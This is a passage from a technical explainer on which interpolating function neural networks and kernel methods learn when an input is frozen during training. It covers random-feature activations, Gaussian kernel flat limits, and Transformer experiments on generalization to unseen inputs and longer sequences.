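2. Producing a function of degree k therefore takes a sum of squared output weights of order ε^(-k).
3. Some interpolator has degree p, so the minimum-norm solution has a sum of at most order ε^(-p).
4. If the squared coefficients of its degree-k terms add up to E, that sum is also at least of order E·ε^(-k). So E is at most of order ε^(k-p), which goes to zero for every k above p.

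This argument doesn't distinguish between interpolators of the same degree. In the earlier example, where the target is x2² + x2 + 1 and x1 is frozen at 1, many quadratics fit the data exactly, and most of them depend on x1. Their norms are all of the same order, so the theorem is equally consistent with any of them.

Pushkin and colleagues ran this problem with two inputs, the activation (1 + z)² and ε = 0.0025. The model learned a quadratic, as the theorem predicts, but the quadratic depended on x1. When they changed the target to the constant 1, which is the only interpolator of degree 0, the same kind of model learned it.

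### What each term costs

To find out which quadratic the model learns, we need the exact norm, not just its order of magnitude. For a model with very many random features, the norm depends only on the *kernel*. The kernel is the product of a feature's values at two inputs x and y, averaged over the random weights.

For the activation (1 + z)², write u = (1, x) and v = (1, y), where the extra 1 goes with the bias. If the weights are normally distributed, the values of z at x and y are normal with mean zero, variances ε|u|² and ε|v|², and covariance ε(u·v). Multiplying out the two squares and averaging gives

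(1 + ε|u|²)(1 + ε|v|²) + 4ε(u·v) + 2ε²(u·v)².

Each part of this sum splits into products of some function at x and the same function at y. Those functions are the building blocks of everything the model can learn:

- one shared block, 1 + ε(1 + x1² + ... + xd²)
- 2√ε times the constant 1, and 2√ε times each input
- √2·ε times the constant 1, and √2·ε times each square
- 2ε times each input, and 2ε times each product of two different inputs.

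Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator that these blocks can form with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The shared block matters most because it is the only one that isn't small. It contains a constant and also the square of every input.

### A constant label with many inputs

Suppose the label is always 1, x1 = 1 throughout training, and ε = 1/d. The other inputs are free and take at least three values each. The model must total 1 on the training data, which it can do in three main ways.

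The first is the shared block. If its coefficient is a, it supplies a constant of about a, but it also adds (a/d)x2², (a/d)x3² and so on, which the model must cancel. Each cancellation needs a coefficient of -a/√2 on the matching square block, which adds a²/2 to the sum of squared coefficients. There are about d squares to cancel, so together they add about (d/2)a².

The second source is the constant among the 2√ε blocks. Supplying an amount t from it takes a coefficient of t/(2√ε), which adds t²/(4ε) = (d/4)t² to the squared norm of the coefficients. The third source is x1, which equals 1 in training and adds the same to the squared norm for the same t. The mixture with the smallest squared norm takes from each source an amount inversely proportional to the squared norm needed to supply one unit from it.

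| Source | Cost of an amount t | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Shared block, with its squares cancelled | (d/2)t² | 1/5 |
| Constant from the bias | (d/4)t² | 2/5 |
| x1 | (d/4)t² | 2/5 |

The first two sources are both constants, so the learned function is

3/5 + (2/5)x1.

Pushkin and colleagues prove that this is the limit as d grows. At x1 = -1 the function outputs 1/5, but the correct label is 1. The lowest-degree interpolator is the constant 1, so the model does not learn it here.

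On two-valued inputs, the squares add up to d at every input, and the shared block is the constant 2 + 1/d. Because nothing has to be cancelled, the penalty for a constant is about 1/4 for any d, while the penalty for x1 is still d/4. This is why the coefficient of x1 shrinks as d grows for two-valued inputs but not for real-valued ones.

The limit is already a good approximation with 15 inputs. Without the large-d approximation, the same blocks give a constant of 0.61 and a coefficient of 0.39 on x1. In an experiment with 1,024 features and normally distributed inputs, Pushkin and colleagues measured 0.624 and 0.374. They also trained the model on integer inputs from -2 to 2, and it again learned a linear function close to the predicted one.

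The calculation extends to any activation c0 + c1z + c2z² in which c2 isn't zero. The three costs change, and the coefficient of x1 tends to

c1²/(2(c0² + c1²)).

For (1 + z)², with c0 = 1 and c1 = 2, this is 2/5. Its maximum is 1/2, which it reaches when c0 = 0. The size of c2 doesn't matter, because a larger square term in the features also makes the blocks that cancel it larger. Pushkin and colleagues found that the lowest-degree result failed for every polynomial activation they tried in this example, including z² + z, (1 + z)³ and (1 + z)⁴.

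### The cost of an exact fit

The squares matter a great deal even though each has a coefficient of only about 1/d. Pushkin and colleagues explain this by splitting the training loss of a sparse problem into two parts. One is the loss of a small problem in the relevant inputs alone, whose features have variance 1/d. The other penalizes any variation of the output with the irrelevant inputs. The first part alone would lead to the lowest-degree interpolator, as in the small-feature regime, but the second can change the outcome.

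In the example, a model could use half the shared block and cancel nothing, at a cost of only 1/4. With standard normal inputs, its output would average about 1 and vary slightly, giving a mean squared error of about 1/(2d), or 0.03 for 15 inputs. Removing this error raises the cost to about d/10 and gives x1 most of its coefficient.

Gradient descent fits the shared block first, and at that point the coefficient of x1 is only about 1/d. In the second stage, the coefficient rises towards 2/5 as the remaining error falls. This stage takes longer than the first by a factor of order d². A model stopped at a training error of 0.03 would hardly depend on x1, and training it further to a perfect fit would make it worse on the unseen domain.

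### A quadratic target with tiny weights

For the earlier target x2² + x2 + 1, with two inputs, x1 frozen at 1, and ε tending to zero, the same blocks determine which of the tied quadratics the model learns.

The expensive term is x2². Taken entirely from its own block, it costs 1/(2ε²), and every interpolator has to include it. But the shared block also contains a little of x2². With coefficient a it supplies aε of the term, which lowers the cost of the rest to

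(1 - aε)²/(2ε²) = 1/(2ε²) - a/ε + a²/2.

The saving of a/ε is large when ε is small, which favors heavy use of the shared block. However, that block also adds a constant of a. On the training data, the constant and the coefficient of x1 must add up to 1, so the model has to remove a surplus of a - 1. Subtracting a constant and subtracting a multiple of x1 carry equal penalties, so the model removes half the surplus each way, which adds a penalty of (a - 1)²/(8ε).

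The best a therefore minimizes (a - 1)²/8 - a, which gives a = 5. The surplus is 4, and the model subtracts 2 as a constant and 2 as a multiple of x1. In the limit it learns

x2² + x2 + 3 - 2x1.

At x1 = 1 this equals the target. At x1 = -1 it is too high by 4 whatever x2 is, and at x1 = 3 it is too low by 4. For ε = 0.0025, the value in the experiment, the exact minimum-norm solution has a coefficient of -1.92 on x1, which is close to the limit.

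The simplest way to produce x2² overshoots the constant, and the frozen input x1 provides part of the correction because it acts as a constant in training. If the coefficients of the squares in the target add up to q, the learned function is the target plus 2q(1 - x1). Targets such as x2² - x3², whose squares cancel, and x2x3, which has no squares, therefore cause no dependence on x1.

The learned function isn't the minimum-profile interpolator, because the target fits the data with the same degree-2 terms and a smaller degree-1 entry (1 instead of 5). On two-valued inputs each term has a separate cost, but with real-valued inputs the coefficients of x2² and the constant are correlated. Their interaction adds to the cost at order 1/ε, the same order as a linear term, so it can outweigh the preference for a small coefficient on x1. Pushkin and colleagues say that bounding the cost despite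 such correlations is the new and most technical part of their proof.

### Standard activations

Most networks don't use polynomial activations, so Pushkin and colleagues also tested four other activations on the constant-label problem, with 15 normally distributed inputs and 1,024 features. Sigmoid is 1/(1 + exp(-z)), softplus is log(1 + exp(z)), and shifted ReLU is ReLU minus 1. The small-feature runs used ε = 0.0009. The table gives the constant and the coefficient of x1 in each learned function, which should be 1 and 0, respectively.

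| Activation | Constant, small-feature | x1, small-feature | Constant, sparse | x1, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.624 | 0.374 |
| ReLU | 0.564 | 0.430 | 0.564 | 0.431 |
| Shifted ReLU | 1.000 | -0.001 | 0.782 | 0.217 |
| Sigmoid | 1.000 | -0.001 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| Softplus | 1.000 | -0.001 | 0.789 | 0.208 |

ReLU gives practically the same result in both regimes. Shrinking every first-layer weight and bias by the same positive factor shrinks z and the ReLU output by that factor, and larger output weights compensate exactly. The minimum-norm function is therefore the same for every ε, so making the first-layer weights and biases smaller can't remove the dependence on x1.

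ReLU splits the label almost evenly between the constant term and x1. Because ReLU(0) = 0, the features contain only what the weights and biases produce as the weights shrink. The bias acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and x1 also always equals 1 in training, so the two have the same effect during training. If the learned function were exactly linear, each would contribute 1/2, as in the two-parameter model b + w·x1. A curved function can have the same symmetry with slightly unequal coefficients.

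Shifting ReLU down by 1 puts a constant of -1 into every feature, however small the weights are. The coefficients needed to produce a constant then stay bounded as ε goes to zero, while those needed to produce x1 grow in proportion to 1/ε, so the model learns the constant. Pushkin and colleagues conjecture that the lowest-degree result extends to non-polynomial activations only if the activation is nonzero at zero. The polynomial z² + z shows why the theorem needs this condition. It is zero at zero, and a model that uses it as the activation learns 1/2 + x1/2 in the small-feature limit when the label is constant.

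In the sparse regime, an activation with a nonzero value at zero isn't enough. The average of a shifted ReLU feature over the random weights is about 0.4σ − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of z and depends on the length of the input vector. The constant is therefore mixed with a function of the input's length, just as it was mixed with squares for (1 + z)². Softplus has the same problem.

Sigmoid is different because it equals 1/2 plus an odd function (one that changes sign when z does). The odd part averages to zero over the random weights, so the average feature is exactly 1/2 at every input. The model can therefore produce a constant without having to cancel any dependence on the inputs, and x1 gets a coefficient of only 0.007. This reasoning applies whether or not the inputs are two-valued.

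The small-feature result for (1 + z)² is slightly better than the minimum-norm calculation predicts. At ε = 0.0009 the exact solution has a coefficient of about 0.03 on x1, while the runs gave 0.001 with a spread of 0.003. This is probably because training ended before the squares had completely disappeared, since the first stage of training alone would give about 0.004. The theorem's limit is the constant in any case, but incomplete training probably also contributed to the measured values.

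### Can the degree rise further?

With the activation (1 + z)², the model learns a function one degree above the minimum. To see whether the gap could be larger, Pushkin and colleagues trained a model with the activation (1 + z)⁴ on the same constant label. With 15 inputs and 300,000 random features, it learned a quadratic function of x1, two degrees above the minimum. They conjecture that the gap can become arbitrarily large as the degree of the activation rises.

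One run with 15 inputs is not enough to tell whether the quadratic part persists as the number of inputs grows. For (1 + z)², the exact solution also contains a small x1² term, whose coefficient is about 0.025 at d = 15 and shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The quadratic term in the (1 + z)⁴ run could be a larger effect of the same kind, in which case the limit would be linear. Runs with more inputs would show which is the case.

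### When low degree leaves no choice

The sparse regime doesn't always lead to a higher degree than necessary. In another experiment, Pushkin and colleagues used the target x1x2 and training data in which at least one of x1 and x2 always equals 1. Here x1 + x2 - 1 is the only interpolator of degree 1. With 15 inputs and 40,000 features, the models came close to it with each of the four standard activations.

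| Activation | Constant | x1 | x2 | x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | -0.952 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.042 |
| Shifted ReLU | -0.957 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.039 |
| Sigmoid | -1.013 | 0.996 | 0.996 | -0.001 |
| Softplus | -0.975 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.022 |

ReLU, which had failed on the constant label, does well here because the training data distinguish the constant from x1 and x2. Each input varies in some examples, so no nonzero linear function is zero on all the data, and the model can't replace a constant with x1. To depart from x1 + x2 - 1, it would have to add a multiple of (x1 - 1)(x2 - 1), which is much more complex because it contains a product of two inputs. When x1 is frozen at 1, the model can make the replacement, because 1 - x1 is linear and is zero on all the data.

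Pushkin and colleagues report further exceptions to the low-degree rule for Transformers, and a way of encoding the inputs as complex numbers that restores the rule. Both come up in later sections.

### An activation that leaves the frozen input out

The failures above depend on the activation, and at least one activation avoids them for any target. Suppose the activation is exp(z) and the weights are normal with variance ε. The kernel is then

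exp(ε|u + v|²/2),

which is a product with a separate factor for each input. Since x1 = 1 at every training point, the factor for x1 is the same function of x1 whichever training point it comes from. The learned function is therefore its own value at x1 = 1, with the other inputs unchanged, multiplied by

exp(ε((x1 + 1)² - 4)/2).

At x1 = -1 this equals exp(-2ε), which is about 0.88 for ε = 1/15 and tends to 1 as ε shrinks. So the dependence on x1 fades in both regimes. For the target x2² + x2 + 1, the limit is the target itself, whereas the activation (1 + z)² leads to x2² + x2 + 3 - 2x1. Both functions are quadratics that fit the data, so the choice between them comes from the activation, not from a general preference for low degree.

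### Gaussian kernels

The same product argument applies to the most widely used kernel for real-valued inputs, the Gaussian kernel exp(-c|x - y|²), where a smaller c makes the kernel wider. Kernel interpolation fits the labels with a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one centred on each training point. It is the noise-free case of Gaussian process regression, which *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) describes as a cornerstone of modern Bayesian methods.

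If x1 = 1 at every training point, the fit at any other x1 is the fit at x1 = 1 multiplied by

exp(-c(x1 - 1)²).

The prediction decays towards zero as x1 moves away from the training data in either direction, whatever the target is. For a constant label of 1, the output at x1 = -1 is 0.02 when c = 1 and 0.96 when c = 0.01. So a Gaussian kernel of any fixed width depends on the frozen input, though in a different way from the polynomial models. Subtracting the average label before fitting removes this dependence for a constant target, because the remaining labels are all zero, but not for a target that varies with the other inputs.

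As c goes to zero, the factor tends to 1 at any given x1, and the dependence disappears. This is called the *flat limit*, because the kernel becomes nearly constant over the range of the data. The weights on the copies grow as the kernel flattens, which keeps the fit from becoming constant, and the sum converges to a polynomial.

It was unclear which polynomial Gaussian interpolation converges to when the training points don't determine one uniquely, such as when they all lie in a plane. Schaback (2002) proved in *Multivariate Interpolation by Polynomials and Radial Basis Functions* that it always converges to de Boor and Ron's least interpolant. By the property that de Boor states, this interpolant ignores a frozen input.

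The theorem also covers tied inputs. Larsson and Fornberg (2003), in *Theoretical and computational aspects of multivariate interpolation*, worked out an example with six evenly spaced points on the line x1 = x2, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The label was 1 at the first point and 0 at the others. They computed the flat limit for several smooth kernels, all of which fit the six labels.

- The Gaussian limit depends only on x1 + x2, so it is constant across the line. It equals 1 at (0, 0) and also at (0.5, -0.5).
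- The limit for a kernel built from a Bessel function is also a polynomial, but it changes across the line. It equals 1 at (0, 0) and about -5.8 at (0.5, -0.5).
- Three others, including the multiquadric √(1 + c|x - y|²), have no limit away from the line. At (1, 0) the multiquadric's diverging term is about 0.23/c, which is 23 for c = 0.01.

The diverging terms are zero on the line, and all the kernels agree there in the limit, because exactly one polynomial of degree 5 or less fits the values at six points on a line.

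*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) summarizes the known results on how a kernel's smoothness affects its flat limit. Under certain conditions, infinitely differentiable kernels lead to polynomials, while kernels with only finitely many derivatives lead to polyharmonic splines, which are smooth surfaces built from the distances to the training points.

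Those distances involve x1 even when it was frozen. For example, the kernel exp(-c|x - y|), without the square, can be fitted to two training points, (1, 0) with label 0 and (1, 1) with label 1. As c goes to zero, the fit tends to 1/2 + (d1 - d2)/2, where d1 and d2 are the distances to the first and second points. This equals 1 at (1, 1), matching the label, but 0.62 at (-1, 1). The Gaussian limit for the same training points is x2, which equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (-1, 1).

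In practice, users choose the kernel's width by how well it predicts held-out training points. Barthelmé and colleagues show that the best width can be extremely large, although rounding errors keep standard software from finding it. The held-out points all have x1 = 1, where the factor exp(-c(x1 - 1)²) equals 1 for every c. The chosen width therefore reflects how quickly the labels change with the other inputs, but it also determines how fast the prediction decays as x1 moves away from 1.

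## What Transformers and other networks learn

The proofs so far cover kernels, linear networks and models that train only their last layer. Most networks in use are nonlinear and train every layer, and there is no comparable theorem about which interpolator they reach. The evidence about them comes from experiments on small synthetic tasks, where an experimenter can run the trained network on every possible input, or a large sample of them, and calculate its polynomial.

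A Transformer turns each input into a vector and updates the vectors in a series of layers. The updates use *attention*, in which each position takes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors. Attention alone ignores the order of the inputs, so most Transformers add a *position embedding*, a learned vector for each position.

### Three tasks with 15 inputs

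Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer on three tasks with 15 two-valued inputs, x0 to x14. Every position could attend to every other. They trained on all permitted patterns, minimized squared error and averaged results over ten runs.

| Target | Restriction in training | Minimum-profile interpolator | Its mean squared error on unseen patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0x1 - 1.25x1x2 + 1.5x0x2 | x0x1x2 = 1 | x2 - 1.25x0 + 1.5x1 | 19.25 |
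| x0x1 | x0 and x1 are never both -1 | x0 + x1 - 1 | 16 |
| x0x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... + x14x0x1 | x0, x1 and x2 are never all -1 | the target with x0x1x2 replaced by x0x1 + x1x2 + x0x2 - x0 - x1 - x2 + 1 | 64 |

On each task, both the Transformer and a random features model learned a function very close to the minimum-profile interpolator. Terms that a lower-degree expression could replace ended with coefficients near zero.

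The third target is a sum over every run of three neighbouring inputs on a circle, so rotating the inputs by one place doesn't change it. On the training data, only one of its 15 terms can be replaced by something of lower degree. A learner that favoured symmetry could have recovered that term from the pattern of the other 14, but the Transformer didn't. The result was similar for the majority of three inputs out of 40, when inputs 1 and 2 were never both -1 in training. None of the four kinds of model that Abbe and colleagues tried recovered the majority function, although it treats the three inputs more equally than the minimum-profile interpolator does.

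### Leakage in perceptrons and mean-field networks

The other two kinds of model were a *multilayer perceptron*, which passes the inputs through several fully connected layers, and a *mean-field network*. The perceptron had four hidden layers with ReLU activations. The mean-field network had one hidden layer of 65,536 units and averaged their contributions to produce its output. With this averaging, the first-layer weights change substantially during training.

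Both learned a mixture of the target and the minimum-profile interpolator. For the missing pair, every interpolator that uses only x0 and x1 can be written as

αx0x1 + (1 - α)(x0 + x1 - 1),

where α is the leakage. Its output at (-1, -1) is 4α - 3, which runs from -3 when there is no leakage to the correct value of 1 when α = 1.

Increasing the number of inputs from 15 to 40 had reduced the random features model's leakage, but it made almost no difference for the perceptron, the mean-field network or the Transformer. Abbe and colleagues expected this because networks that train their first layer can find the few inputs that matter, so the number of irrelevant ones has little effect.

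Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, did make the perceptron leak more on the missing pair. This held up to a rate of 0.2, above which the perceptron couldn't be trained. Even at 0.2, α stayed below 0.5, so the output at the missing pattern was below -1 and had the wrong sign.

In these experiments, the Transformers used the Adam optimizer and the other networks used plain stochastic gradient descent, with different learning rates. Some of the difference in leakage could therefore come from the optimizer rather than the architecture.

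### Frozen inputs at different positions

Language models usually have a *causal mask*, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask gives a Transformer some information about order, so it can work without position embeddings. Abbe and colleagues tried this with 16 inputs. The target was the product of two inputs, one of them frozen at 1. The leakage is the coefficient left on the product.

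| Frozen input | Other input in the product | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | x1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x1 | x0 | -0.02 | 0.02 |
| x14 | x15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x15 | x14 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| x2 | x8 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x8 | x2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x7 | x13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x13 | x7 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two largest values have a standard deviation of only 0.04 over ten runs, so they aren't due to the random seed. Both occur when the frozen input is at one end of the sequence and the other relevant input is next to it. Adjacency alone isn't enough, since freezing x1 instead of x0 gives no leakage. Abbe and colleagues don't identify the cause, and eight placements are too few to do so.

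In the first row, the network learned 0.45x1 + 0.55x0x1. If the target had been x1 alone, the training labels and the trained network would have been the same, but the network's dependence on x0 would have been spurious. When x0 = -1, the learned function becomes -0.10x1, so its output barely depends on x1, the only variable in that target.

### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin and colleagues trained a Transformer on 15 inputs with values from -2 to 2. The label was always 1, and x1 was frozen at 1. The Transformer learned the constant 1 and ignored x1. It did better than a simpler random features model with the activation (1 + z)², which had given x1 a large coefficient on the same task.

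In their other Transformer experiment, the inputs were -1, 0 or 1, the target was x1x2, and at least one of x1 and x2 always equalled 1 in training. The lowest-degree interpolator is again x1 + x2 - 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the coefficients were noisy for the first half of training and then settled close to those of a degree-4 polynomial,

(x1 + x2 - x1² + x1x2 - x2² + x1²x2²)/2.

The measured coefficients of x1, x2 and x1x2 were between 0.499 and 0.501. The coefficients of x1² and x2² were about -0.48, the coefficient of x1²x2² was 0.484, and the rest were within 0.02 of zero.

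The polynomial equals min(x1, x2), the smaller of the two inputs, on all nine combinations of x1 and x2. It fits the training data because when one input is 1, the smaller input is the other one, which is also the product. The minimum and the product differ on the four unseen combinations.

| x1 | x2 | Target x1x2 | min(x1, x2) | x1 + x2 - 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| 0 | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
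| -1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -3 |

The mean squared error is 1.5 for min(x1, x2) and 6.25 for the linear function, so the network did better than it would have with a stricter preference for low degree. The result also fits a preference for short formulas. In the toy language used earlier, min(x1, x2) has three symbols and x1 + x2 - 1 has five, though x1 × x2 also has three.

Pushkin and colleagues mention that the labels of nearby training examples may also influence the result. In all four rows of the table, min(x1, x2) equals the label of the nearest training combination. For example, the nearest training combination to (0, -1) is (1, -1), which has the label -1. But the Transformer receives -1, 0 and 1 as three separate symbols, so it would first have to learn from the labels which symbols are close together.

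A lower learning rate did not clearly restore the low-degree solution. At 0.00001, the rate that had led to the lowest-degree interpolator on two-valued inputs, the coefficients hadn't settled after six million steps. The coefficient of x1x2 was well away from zero and looked likely to become the largest. Abbe and colleagues stopped training once the training error was small, whereas Pushkin and colleagues continued until the coefficients were stable. Early stopping might therefore strengthen the preference for low degree, but neither group tested this.

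### AND with five constant inputs

On two-valued inputs, the minimum is the same as logical AND. Zhou and colleagues used AND to argue that degree is the wrong measure of simplicity for Transformers. Their inputs were strings of 20 bits, and the label was 1 only if every bit was 1. In training, half the examples were all 1s, and the rest had a single 0 in one of the first 15 bits. The last five bits were therefore always 1, and training included only 16 different strings.

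They then tested the network on strings whose only 0 was among the last five bits. A Transformer with a causal mask answered every one correctly, so it had learned to depend on five inputs that never varied in training.

The minimum-profile interpolator, x1 + ... + x15 - 14, ignores those five inputs. It equals 1 for all the new strings containing a 0, where the correct label is 0. Program length in RASP-L, the language Zhou and colleagues use, instead favors checking the whole string, because one line can search it for a 0 and return 1 if there is none. Ignoring the last five places would complicate the program without improving the fit. Zhou and colleagues report that multilayer perceptrons don't follow this prediction. That makes sense, because a perceptron has separate first-layer weights for each input, whereas a Transformer applies the same attention weights at every position.

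The experiment is good evidence against the smallest profile, but it isn't evidence against low degree. The linear function x1 + ... + x20 - 19 also fits all 16 training strings, and it is correct on every test string because no test string has more than one 0. The experiment does show that a Transformer can treat a constant input the same way as the inputs that vary.

The target determines whether the network's dependence on the last five bits is good or bad. If the label had been the AND of only the first 15 bits, the training data would have been identical, but this dependence would have been spurious, and the network would have been wrong whenever the single 0 was among the last five bits.

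### When nearly every input matters

Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND task is a boundary case because none of its 20 inputs is irrelevant. To show the effect of irrelevant inputs, they trained Transformers on a product of four inputs with one of them frozen. With no other inputs, the Transformer almost recovered the full product. As they added a few irrelevant inputs, the coefficient of the full product fell rapidly, and the network went back to ignoring the frozen input.

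This makes it plausible that AND would also change if the strings contained irrelevant bits, but they didn't test this. Their Transformers also used attention in both directions and output a number, unlike those in the AND task.

A preference for short programs could also explain the change. If all the inputs matter, a program can be short by treating every position alike, so it also uses the frozen input. If some inputs are irrelevant, the program already has to specify which positions to use, and it can leave out a frozen one without getting longer.

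The missing pair distinguishes the two explanations better. With only two inputs, a one-line program can search for a -1, return -1 if it finds one and return 1 otherwise. It fits all three seen patterns and gives -1 at the missing one, a leakage of 1/2. Abbe and colleagues report that the Transformer strongly preferred x0 + x1 - 1 on this task, even with very few inputs. This is evidence against program length as the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the shortest program is hard to determine and may differ when the network has to output a number instead of a symbol.

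Neither criterion predicts all the results. The smallest profile works well for two-valued inputs with attention in both directions and at least a few irrelevant inputs. It fails for AND. On the product of three-valued inputs, the network doesn't even reach the lowest possible degree. In both cases, the network's answers match a minimum.

### Longer inputs as an unseen domain

*Length generalization* means learning from short problems and then solving longer ones. It is a case of partial training data. A three-digit number, for example, is a ten-digit number whose first seven digits are frozen at 0. Chen and colleagues describe the problem as training in a low-dimensional space and testing in a higher-dimensional one. They point out that the minimum-profile interpolator never contains a frozen variable, so a learner that reaches it must fail whenever the target depends on inputs that vary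 only in the longer problems.

For parity, the product of all the inputs, length can also mean the number of entries equal to -1, since an entry of 1 doesn't change the product. Abbe and colleagues calculate the minimum-profile interpolator for training data with at most r such entries. Writing each of the k inputs in the product as 1 + (xi - 1) and multiplying out gives a sum of products of the factors xi - 1. Each factor is 0 when xi = 1 and -2 when xi = -1, so a product of more than r different factors is zero on all the training data. Dropping these products leaves the only polynomial of degree r or less that fits the data.

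The polynomial's constant term is, apart from its sign, the number of ways to choose r items from k - 1. Parity has no constant term, so the mean squared error over the whole input space is larger than the square of that number. With 15 inputs and r = 7 the number is 3,432, which gives the error of more than 11 million mentioned earlier. The error is already large just outside the training domain. On an input with eight entries of -1, one more than in training, the polynomial gives -255 and the correct label is 1.

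Real networks don't follow this polynomial exactly. Abbe and colleagues trained a perceptron on 15-input parity, allowing at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 entries of -1, or any number. As the limit fell, the coefficient of the full product shrank and the lower-degree coefficients grew, so the network gradually moved towards the low-degree solution.

The same tendency can help when the training data do cover the whole space. Abbe and colleagues trained a perceptron first on examples with few entries of -1 and then on examples with progressively more, so that it could build up the product a few inputs at a time. With this ordering, it learned the parity of 30 inputs. The same network failed when trained on examples in random order, even with 100,000 of them.

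### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Zhou and colleagues trained Transformers to write out their answers one symbol at a time, as a language model does, and found that performance on problems longer than those in training depended heavily on the task. Networks trained to count from one number to another in at most 50 steps counted nearly perfectly for 100 steps. On parity and ordinary addition, networks did no better than chance once the problems were five or more symbols longer than those in training.

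Changing what the network had to write could improve the results. For parity, each bit was labelled with a letter, and the network wrote down the running parity after each 1. Each new symbol then depends only on the last running value and the next 1, however long the input is. All the networks trained this way on lengths up to 40 were perfect at length 50. But the designer has to know a correct procedure for the task and put it into the training examples.

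The choice of training examples mattered too. Networks trained to count only sequences of one fixed length didn't generalize to other lengths at all. In addition problems with random numbers, long chains of carried digits are rare, so they are nearly an unseen domain even at the training lengths. Networks trained on random numbers with labelled digits failed on longer problems with long chains when they wrote the answer from left to right. When Zhou and colleagues sampled chains of all lengths equally often, networks generalized to these longer problems. Unlike the instructions for parity, this change gives the network more information about the target without assuming anything about the unseen domain.

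### Sharing weights between positions

Position embeddings can also connect short inputs with long ones. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified attention model in which the weight between two positions depends only on where they are. With *absolute* embeddings, each position has its own vector. If training never goes beyond position 5, the data don't constrain the weights between two later positions, and those weights end at zero when training starts from very small values. The model therefore fails on any target that needs them.

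With *relative* embeddings, one parameter sets the weight for every pair of positions at the same distance, so positions 3 and 5 have the same weight as positions 8 and 10. Chen and colleagues prove that, for targets this model can represent, it extends correctly to longer inputs exactly when the target uses only distances that occur in the short inputs. This assumes that the rule is the same everywhere in the input.

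That assumption can be right about the task but not fit the way the data are written. In an addition problem written as text, the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. Chen and colleagues designed an embedding that measures distances from markers such as the plus sign and then compares those distances. On a copying task, models trained on lengths 1 to 5 failed on lengths 6 to 10 with ordinary relative embeddings but succeeded with the new ones. A Transformer with the new embeddings trained on four-digit addition problems reached nearly perfect accuracy on five-digit ones.

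### Penalizing asymmetry

For the circular target with 15 terms, Abbe and colleagues tried to steer the Transformer towards a symmetric function. During training they took random input patterns, including unseen ones, shuffled the order of the inputs, and penalized the squared difference between the network's outputs before and after the shuffle. The penalty needs no labels because it only compares two of the network's outputs.

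Without the penalty, the mean squared error over all patterns was 8.14. The exact minimum-profile interpolator would have a mean squared error of 8, because its output is off by 8 on one pattern in eight. With the penalty, the error fell to 0.95, and the network mostly recovered the term x0x1x2.

The penalty assumes more symmetry than the target has. Moving all the inputs round the circle leaves the target unchanged, but most other shuffles don't, so the target itself incurs a penalty. A calculation shows why the method works anyway. Consider the functions

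f + c(1 - x0)(1 - x1)(1 - x2),

where f is the target. All of them fit the training data, and c = 1 gives the minimum-profile interpolator. The average penalty is 37.8 at c = 1 and 29.0 at c = 0, the target. It is lowest, at 28.7, when c is about 0.15. The penalty therefore favors a function near the target, though not exactly the target.

Using only shifts around the circle would match the target's real symmetry, but it requires knowing that the inputs form a circle. Any pattern with at least one entry of 1 can be shifted into the training domain, so an interpolator with shift symmetry is correct on every pattern except possibly the one of fifteen -1s.

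### Attention masks

Ma and colleagues (2026) instead build in knowledge of which inputs the target combines. They add a number to each attention score before the network turns the scores into weights. For pairs of positions that should interact, this number starts close to zero, so attention works normally. For other pairs, it starts well below zero, which suppresses attention between them. Training can change these numbers along with the rest of the network.

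This mask raised unseen accuracy on the missing pair from 0 to 100 percent. Masks that started at random or uniform values left the accuracy at 0, so the improvement doesn't come from the extra parameters. A mask with the right pattern, kept fixed during training, averaged 80 percent over five runs, with a spread consistent with four successes and one failure.

The location of the information in the network also mattered. When Ma and colleagues set the starting weights in the attention layers to produce nearly the same attention pattern as the mask, accuracy on the unseen pattern was still 0. Training quickly erased the attention pattern, whereas the mask kept it. The researchers attribute this partly to the gradients. The effect of an ordinary attention weight depends on the size of the vectors it multiplies, while the effect of a mask entry doesn't, and mask entries that strongly encourage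 attention hardly respond to training.

Their unmasked Transformers seem to leak more than those of Abbe and colleagues. The error on the missing pair was 1.41, compared with 4 for the exact minimum-profile interpolator, if the test inputs cover the space evenly. That corresponds to a leakage of about 0.4 and an output of about -1.4 at the missing pattern. On the majority task, the unmasked network averaged 60 percent with a standard deviation of 22, which is consistent with four runs near 50 percent and one near 100. The minimum-profile interpolator scores 50 percent on this task, so one run in five probably reached a function with the right signs.

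For the circular target, the mask reduced the error from 4.00 to 0.01. It was much less successful on the first of the three original tasks, where x0x1x2 = 1 in training. Although the mask encoded the right interactions, the mean squared error on unseen patterns fell from 14.98 to 5.44, which is slightly worse than the 4.81 a network would get by outputting 0 on all of those patterns.

Ma and colleagues call knowledge of the right mask an oracle assumption, meaning that a user may have no way of getting it. The training data don't determine the right mask either. The three seen labels fit min(x0, x1) as well as x0x1, but the correct output of min(x0, x1) at (-1, -1) is -1. If min(x0, x1) had been the target, the unmasked network would have had the right sign there and the masked network the wrong one.

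## The same problem in image classifiers and language models

In the small tasks so far, the inputs were a short list of variables, the restriction on the training data held in every example, and a formula gave the correct output on the unseen domain. For image classifiers and language models, these hold only approximately.

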